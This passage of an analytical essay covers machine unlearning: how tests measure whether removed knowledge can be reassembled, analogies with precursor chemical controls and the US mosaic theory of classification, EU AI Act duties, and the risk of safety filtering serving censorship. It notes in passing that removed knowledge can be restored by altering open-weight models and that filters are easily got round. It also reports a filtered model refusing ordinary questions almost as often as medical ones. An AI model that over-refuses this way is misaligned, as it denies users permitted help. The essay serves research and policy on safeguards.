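The text could therefore have contained the answers, but it probably didn't, because the computer had optimized it on fewer than ten questions. In another experiment, however, a text of this kind raised the score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent for a model that had not undergone unlearning. A higher score after adding such a text therefore doesn't prove that removed knowledge has returned.

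Feng and colleagues propose that testers add as little information as possible and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may supply. This is sensible for detecting residual knowledge, but in tests of reassembly a budget of zero would exclude cases that matter, such as a user who tells the model that tigers are large striped cats. A better control is to give a retrained model the same hint.

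### What a score should be compared with

A model that never trained on the forget set can have a leakage score well above zero, even though zero seems the natural target. The table gives Reisizadeh and colleagues' estimates of the chance that a model reveals a fact about an invented author at least once.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
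| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's score of 0.745 is about halfway to the retrained model's score, which is the best that unlearning in the strict sense could achieve, though it would look like an almost total failure if the target were zero. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the retrained model. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed, repeatedly collects revealing answers and adds them to the forget set. It scores so low that it must be suppressing answers that a model could reach without the removed data.

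*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same problem with this collection of questions. A retrained model often answered correctly, even when the answer seemed hard to guess, possibly because the retained and removed authors are similar. For instance, there are a limited number of plausible fields of study for an author.

Researchers can check the tests themselves by using models that were never trained on the target knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares 30 models trained with that knowledge and 30 trained without it. A useful measure should give the two groups clearly different scores. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle both images and text. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for also comparing a model's internal representations with those of a retrained model, because correct-looking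 outputs can hide recoverable knowledge.

A retrained model shows whether the removal worked, but judging whether the remaining ability matters also requires a comparison with what people can already do without the model. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches or open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tests, so whether a model passes or fails such a test may make no difference to what people can do.

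*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned novices to work on five laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. The result provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but researchers could adapt the design to test removal by adding a third group that uses a model with the relevant knowledge removed. They could then see whether removal reduced the help that people got, and whether the permitted components still helped more than the internet alone.

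### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers often can't test the real target, so they use a stand-in. Creţu and colleagues' experiments use a child wearing glasses. Other stand-ins include invented authors in place of private people and public biology questions in place of dangerous ones.

A stand-in is useful only if it responds to removal as the target does. Ordinary photographs often show children wearing glasses, so a filter that misses some pictures of children may leave examples of the whole combination, which the model then doesn't have to build from parts. Tests with invented authors have the opposite problem, because facts that a model learned late in training may be unusually easy to remove.

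Brown and colleagues' results raise doubts about the public biology questions. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, which suggests the models didn't treat them as dangerous. A test built on these questions therefore can't show how well trained refusals would protect the real target. Across ten models, WMDP-Bio scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores on harder biology tests, where 1 would mean both put the models in the same order. Lowering a model's score on these questions may therefore have little effect on its wider ability in biology.

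Using several stand-ins would help, especially if they differ in how common they are in the training data or how much reasoning they require. If a method works on all of them, its success is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. However, the real target may differ from every stand-in in a way that nobody has noticed.

### Counting tries

A single failure to produce a picture means little, because a user can simply ask again. Creţu and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the number of tries needed. Let r be the probability that one try succeeds, and α the probability of success that the tester chooses. The measure is the smallest n for which

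1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α.

Suppose an image generator draws a recognizable panda on a bicycle in 20 percent of tries, so r = 0.2, and the tester chooses α = 0.95. Thirteen tries give a 94.5 percent chance of at least one success and 14 give 95.6 percent, so n is 14. If erasure reduces r by 90 percent, to 0.02, n rises to 149. At five seconds a picture, that only lengthens the user's wait from about one minute to about 12. In the child-filtering study, n was at most 12 even for the filtered models.

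The formula also gives the number of tries a tester needs. A hundred failures in a row make it unlikely that r is 3 percent or more, but ruling out an r of 1 percent or more with the same confidence takes 299. A report that the model never produced the output is therefore incomplete without the number of tries.

For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues add the time someone needs to alter the model first. If altering it takes t₁ and each of n tries takes t₂, the total is t₁ + t₂ · n, which the developer can compare with how long the protection should last. Because altering existing models is quick, a large n for the released version may offer little protection.

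The calculation assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. This is reasonable for repeated requests for one picture, but not for an average over many facts. If every fact about the invented authors had the retrained model's average chance of 0.169, eight answers would reveal a given fact 77 percent of the time, and 128 answers would almost always reveal it. The measured figures were 38 and 62 percent, because the model produces some facts easily and others hardly ever. Calculating n separately for each target is more informative.

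Extra tries also help less when the user can't tell which one succeeded. Anyone can pick out the panda on a bicycle from 14 pictures, but someone with 128 different answers to a factual question still has to find out which one is right.

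## What ingredient controls suggest for governing AI models

If tests show that a model can still rebuild a removed output, its developer must decide what else to restrict, and governments must decide what to require. Regulators of precursors have long faced a similar choice, and each of their tools has a rough counterpart for AI models. Some of these counterparts come from AI research, and others are only analogies with precursor law.

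| Precursor control | Nearest measure for AI models | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Graded lists | Stricter limits on knowledge with more risk and fewer ordinary uses | Analogy |
| Family listing | Removing a theme along with its variants | Method by Nie and colleagues; its use as a rule is an analogy |
| Prohibition by purpose | Screening requests and answers for harmful use | Filters proposed by Shumailov and colleagues; judging by purpose is an analogy |
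| Checks on buyers | A filtered model for the public and a full one for vetted users | Proposal by Rathi and Radford |
| Reports of suspicious orders | Reports of suspicious patterns of questions | Analogy |
| Shared surveillance list | A confidential list of removed outputs that models can rebuild | Analogy |

### Lists, families and purposes

A graded list for AI would sort knowledge by its risk and ordinary uses, as drug law separates close precursors from common solvents. Developers might keep specialist details with hardly any legitimate use out of every model, reserve more useful material for certain users, and only monitor questions about general science. This would help against reassembly because it covers the components as well as the finished output. The pledge to separate pictures of children from adult content already covers components, though with only one level of restriction.

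Listing what to control is harder for training text than for chemicals. A laboratory can test a drum for a chemical because the chemical has a definite structure, but a fact can appear in thousands of different sentences, and a passage can help a model learn something without mentioning it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem in their own filter. It looks for text about a subject, but they want to remove text that improves a dangerous ability, and the filter may miss some of it.

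Listing a whole family of chemicals prevents producers from evading the law by slightly changing a molecule. AI developers can attempt the same by erasing a theme and all its variants, as CoGFD does for images, or by making a data filter stricter. Either method would block some close substitutes for a removed component. But ideas have no shared structure marking where a family ends, and most neighbouring ideas are useful. When Rathi and Radford made their filter remove more of the training text, large enough models lost more medical ability relative to other abilities, but performance also fell in all areas.

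The comparison works best for designer precursors, whose counterpart is specialist detail that few people need for a legitimate purpose. Developers may have an advantage here, because a model can't deduce an arbitrary detail from general knowledge the way producers can make a designer precursor from common chemicals.

A prohibition by purpose could cover routes that are missing from every list, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how a user or a model will combine the components. For AI, it might consist of terms of use that forbid a harmful purpose and filters that detect signs of one. However, purpose is hard to infer from a single question, since a student and a criminal may ask it in the same words. The size of a state's chemical stockpile can be evidence of what the state intends, but a single question has no quantity. The number and pattern of a user's questions might partly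 replace quantity as evidence, as long as the provider can see them.

### Buyers, suspicious orders and shared lists

Rathi and Radford propose that developers of closed models offer a filtered version to the general public and a fully capable one to trusted users. This is the closest equivalent to requiring a licence for a strictly controlled precursor. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer wouldn't have to train two models from scratch. It could teach a filtered model the dual-use material later at a reasonable cost.

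Tiered access eases a recurring conflict in the research on removal, which is that protecting against reassembly often means removing facts that honest users need. A hospital could have a model with medical knowledge even if the public version lacked it. But everybody else could be much worse off. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment gave mostly wrong answers to ordinary health questions, and few people with such a question would apply for special access. The public model would also keep general science, so it might still rebuild some of what the developer removed.

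The proposal is harder to apply to open-weight models. Rathi and Radford expect that an adversary would need considerable resources to restore the removed knowledge. The amount depends on the model's size and on who has the data, and it was small for the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues.

An AI equivalent of suspicious-order reports would address harm spread over several answers, because a provider could look at a user's questions together. But many chemical companies struggle to recognize a suspicious order, even though they know roughly how much an ordinary customer buys. An AI provider may know only an account name and some questions, and people ask about strange subjects for school, for a novel or out of curiosity.

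False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose one user in a million has a harmful purpose, and a detector wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Even if the detector caught every harmful user, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each one. Sending all those conversations to the police would intrude on many people for little gain, so human reviewers would have to check them first.

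Developers could also share a confidential list, like the International Narcotics Control Board's surveillance list of chemicals not under international control. It might record which removed outputs their models had rebuilt and which retained facts made this possible. Models learn from much of the same public text, so if one model can rebuild an output from certain facts, others probably can too.

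A list of harmless facts that combine into a harmful one would be more dangerous to share than a list of chemicals. A trafficker who learns the name of a substitute chemical still has to find a supplier and make the drug, but someone who obtains the list of facts has little left to do. Developers could share only the general subjects, which would be safer, but other developers would learn much less about what to test.

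### Why knowledge is harder to control than chemicals

Making a drug uses up the precursor, so producers have to keep buying it, and each purchase gives authorities another chance to notice. But someone who has received an answer from an AI model can use it indefinitely without asking again. Precursor rules also depend on quantities, and there is no comparable way to measure answers.

Copying also makes diversion harder to detect. If someone diverts three tons of a chemical from a factory, its stock falls by that amount, and an inspector can compare what remains with the accounts. A vetted user who passes on an answer still has it, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

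With an AI model, there is also no shipment to inspect. An importing authority has days to check a planned delivery of a listed chemical, while a chatbot answers in seconds and a download crosses borders without passing through customs. But the developer of a closed model has one advantage over a customs officer, because every question arrives at computers the developer controls and can be screened there. The developer loses that advantage if it releases the model's parameters.

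Releasing an open-weight model is also permanent in practice. When regulators list a chemical, they can control later sales, and users gradually consume the existing stock. A developer can stop offering a model for download but can't recall the copies other people have, so controls have to come before release. The closest precedent in drug law for such early controls is the UN's listing of 16 designer precursors, most of which authorities had never detected.

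### Combined information in US law

American secrecy law is a closer analogy, because it also deals with harmless pieces of information that become sensitive when combined. A cake order, a room booking and a list of somebody's friends are each unremarkable, but together they can reveal a surprise party. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, and lawyers call the argument based on it the mosaic theory.

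President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classified information. Section 1.7(e), on compilations, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, which require that disclosure would do enough harm, and must not be "otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

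A court accepted this kind of claim in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). A newspaper reporter had requested the Army's ratings of all 168 of its major combat units under the Freedom of Information Act. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) describes the case. An Army regulation stated that the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, and a district court ordered the Army to release them all. It reasoned that different people could otherwise request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would soon notice such an attempt and refuse those requests too.

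The court of appeals sided with the Army. It held that the government can withhold a sensitive compilation even if the parts are not necessarily classified, according to *Significant New Decisions*, a Justice Department summary in FOIA Update. The Army had argued that the ratings together could give insight into its overall capability. As Quist notes, the judges relied on sworn statements from three generals and gave great weight to the Army's interpretation of its own regulation. The Army had also changed that regulation immediately after refusing the reporter's request, so that even one unit's ratings became classified.

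The change suggests that the Army didn't regard the separate ratings as harmless. Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site writing under an earlier order, argues that this is generally true of such cases. His argument rests on the "keystone" principle that officials can't divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If a finished jigsaw puzzle shows something secret, at least one piece has to stay secret. When a compilation reveals too much, officials should therefore classify some of the pieces and not just the compilation.

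Deep unlearning follows the same principle, since it removes at least one fact from every supporting path. Quist also quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin about a case in which no single piece is the key. Each shipping record shows only a small quantity, but the total is sensitive, so officials have to classify enough records that nobody can work out the total from the rest. Filtering children out of an image generator's training data is a similar problem, because no single photograph matters but the model can learn from the millions that remain.

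Quist argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either, because adding zeros gives zero. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, which contradicts the mosaic theory. He also gives an exception. Suppose three documents each have a risk of 2 and a benefit of 3, so that releasing any one seems worthwhile. If all three provide the same benefit, releasing them together has a risk of 6 and a benefit of only 3. An AI developer who approves components one at a time could likewise accept a total risk that exceeds the total benefit.

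Quist treats a compilation differently if the compiler has added expert judgement. A clerk who alphabetises public records adds no information, but a scientist who selects the reliable results and comments on them adds information that may need protection. A language model can do either job. When it picks out the relevant facts and explains how they fit together, it is doing the scientist's work, so pointing out that every fact was already in a library isn't a complete defence.

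The choice between classifying a piece and classifying only the compilation is much like the choice about Anna's year of birth. The Army could protect its compilation because it held the separate ratings and could withhold them too. A developer can restrict a combination in its own model, but it cannot control textbooks or other companies' models.

### How a mosaic claim can justify almost anything

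Few critics deny that harmless facts can combine into something sensitive. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this idea uncontroversial as a description of the world but points out that people usually use it as an argument, for example to justify withholding information. In a 2005 note for the Yale Law Journal, David Pozen found that federal agencies had relied on the theory more aggressively since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The note's abstract, reproduced on freegovinfo.info, describes the theory as essentially valid but open to abuse and overly broad use.

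Pozen's main complaint, as he told WNYC Studios in *Sum of its parts*, is that a mosaic claim is close to impossible to rebut. A person who wants a document would have to show, without knowing what an adversary already has, that no adversary could ever combine it with anything else to cause harm. Charles Davis, who has studied government secrecy for 20 years, similarly told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding a very wide range of material.

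The blog emptywheel quotes a court opinion in a case about a worker at a shop on a military base. The judge wrote that stock levels of sunglasses or rehydration drinks might hint at a deployment. This may well be true, but if it is enough to make sunglasses a security matter, the same reasoning applies to almost anything.

A developer could use the same reasoning to remove most of chemistry, since almost any fact might help somebody rebuild something. But a claim about a model is easier to test than a claim about an unknown spy. The developer can compare models with and without a component to see whether removing it makes the output harder to rebuild. If it doesn't, the case for removal is weak. The test covers only the models and routes the developer tries, so it can't completely settle the matter, but it gives critics a result they can dispute.

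### Filtering use instead of removing knowledge

If developers would have to damage a model's ordinary knowledge to block every way of reassembling a harmful output, they may do better to keep that knowledge and screen how people use it. Shumailov and colleagues partly support this approach, since they want developers to keep filtering even after exact unlearning.

Filters have limits because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Training a model to treat some knowledge as forbidden requires developers to foresee the harmful uses, and the model's refusals can show users which subjects are sensitive.

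Rathi and Radford put more weight on removal. They point out that people have found easy ways around even the filters on closed models, and consider data filtering the safer option until something better exists. But they call it a "blunt instrument" and concede that it suits dual-use knowledge poorly, since the concern there is how the model behaves towards a user, not everything it knows. They therefore recommend combining it with other safeguards.

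Whether the safeguards reinforce each other depends on the filter. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering made refusals more reliable, but the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who chose document filtering could therefore make a later safeguard less effective.

Much of this disagreement depends on how developers release their models. Screening how people use a closed model is attractive because honest users keep access to its knowledge and the developer can improve the filter at any time. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out, so its developer has to rely on what the model doesn't know and how hard it is to teach it the missing knowledge.

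### Who is responsible for a combined harm

If a user combines harmless knowledge into something harmful, several people could be to blame. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to an old philosophical question about whether responsibility belongs to the person who carries out an act, the person who orders it, the tool's manufacturer or its designer. They leave that question open, but conclude that unlearning shouldn't be the only means of enforcing a content policy, because different people can supply different pieces of knowledge.

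Precursor law suggests holding people responsible if they combine the parts for a harmful purpose. In Britain, supplying a listed precursor is an offence if the supplier knows or suspects that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. A similar rule for AI would leave teachers, publishers and developers free to provide ordinary knowledge, and no one would have to decide which facts to remove.

This answer works less well when the model does the combining. Someone might ask about Anna's family and receive her year of birth, which the model inferred from two permitted facts. The user meant no harm, and the people who recorded the separate facts couldn't have known what a model would do with them. Only the developer could have found out. Punishing a user afterwards is also a poor remedy if the harm is irreversible or nobody can identify the user.

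The British rule's emphasis on what a person knew or suspected could apply to developers too. A developer would be responsible for harmful combinations that reasonable tests would have revealed, and a user would be responsible for deliberately seeking one. Cases would be difficult when a user supplied unusual information that no tester could have expected.

### What EU law requires of developers

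The European Union's AI Act already requires some developers to reduce risk, and Marino and colleagues explain how this duty might apply to unlearning. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as large-scale danger to public health or safety, must mitigate that risk. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 requires providers to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

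These duties concern what a system might do, so a developer who perfectly removed a set of documents would not satisfy them if the model could still assemble the dangerous output. Marino and colleagues warn of this and argue that developers should measure the behaviour they want to change. A developer would find it hard to call reassembly unforeseeable now that researchers have published so much about it.

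However, a general duty to mitigate risk doesn't specify any particular test. An early draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models listed cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic risks, and the final code gives examples of safety measures. It is unclear whether the code or any current law requires developers to test for harm from combined components.

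Removal can also fall short of a legal duty under copyright law. EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their works mined for data. Marino and colleagues assume that if a developer trains on such a work anyway, unlearning can't cure the violation, because it happened during training. Even retraining without the work might not prevent a new violation, since the model could still draw a recognizable likeness.

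### Removal as a tool of censorship

The rules so far assume that whoever decides what to remove has good intentions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that developers and governments can use the same safety methods to hide political facts. A data filter can remove other topics as well as information about weapons. They discuss filtering, training after the main run and controls at the time of use. They don't mention unlearning by name, but their argument also applies to it.

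Ball and Hackemann base this partly on press reports from China. Companies there use keyword lists to filter politically unwelcome material out of training data, much as a biology filter starts with keywords. The regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also cite evidence that Western models censor their answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, probably because censorship has shaped the text available for training.

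Ball and Hackemann rate data filtering as the most expensive of these methods but also the deepest, since a model can't output information it never learned unless someone supplies it later. Safety researchers value it for the same reason. Making removed knowledge harder to recover would help a censor as much as a developer worried about weapons.

Ball and Hackemann consider two opposing replies. One is that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, and courts in democracies protect free speech. This is partly convincing, but everyone can see a ban, while a user may never notice that a fact is missing. The other is that researchers should stop this work altogether, and that ways around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance for freedom. Ball and Hackemann reject this because people also need protection from serious harm.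 They recommend more transparency, independent audits, tests for suppressed information and competition between many different models.

Reassembly also limits censorship, because a model may still infer that something happened if a government removes an event but leaves the surrounding history. Methods that find and remove supporting facts would prevent this, so the censorship objection is especially strong against deep unlearning. A confidential list shared by all developers would make the problem worse, because every model might then lack the same facts, and users could not discover the omissions by comparing models.

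The American order on classified information has some safeguards that AI developers could borrow. Officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and they may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. They may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. In most cases they must set a date for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25. People with authorized access can challenge a classification decision without retaliation.

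These limits haven't prevented overbroad mosaic claims, so they would need independent enforcement. An AI developer could record the harm that justifies each removal and a date for reviewing it. An outside auditor could then check the full list for political or commercial targets without publishing its sensitive details.
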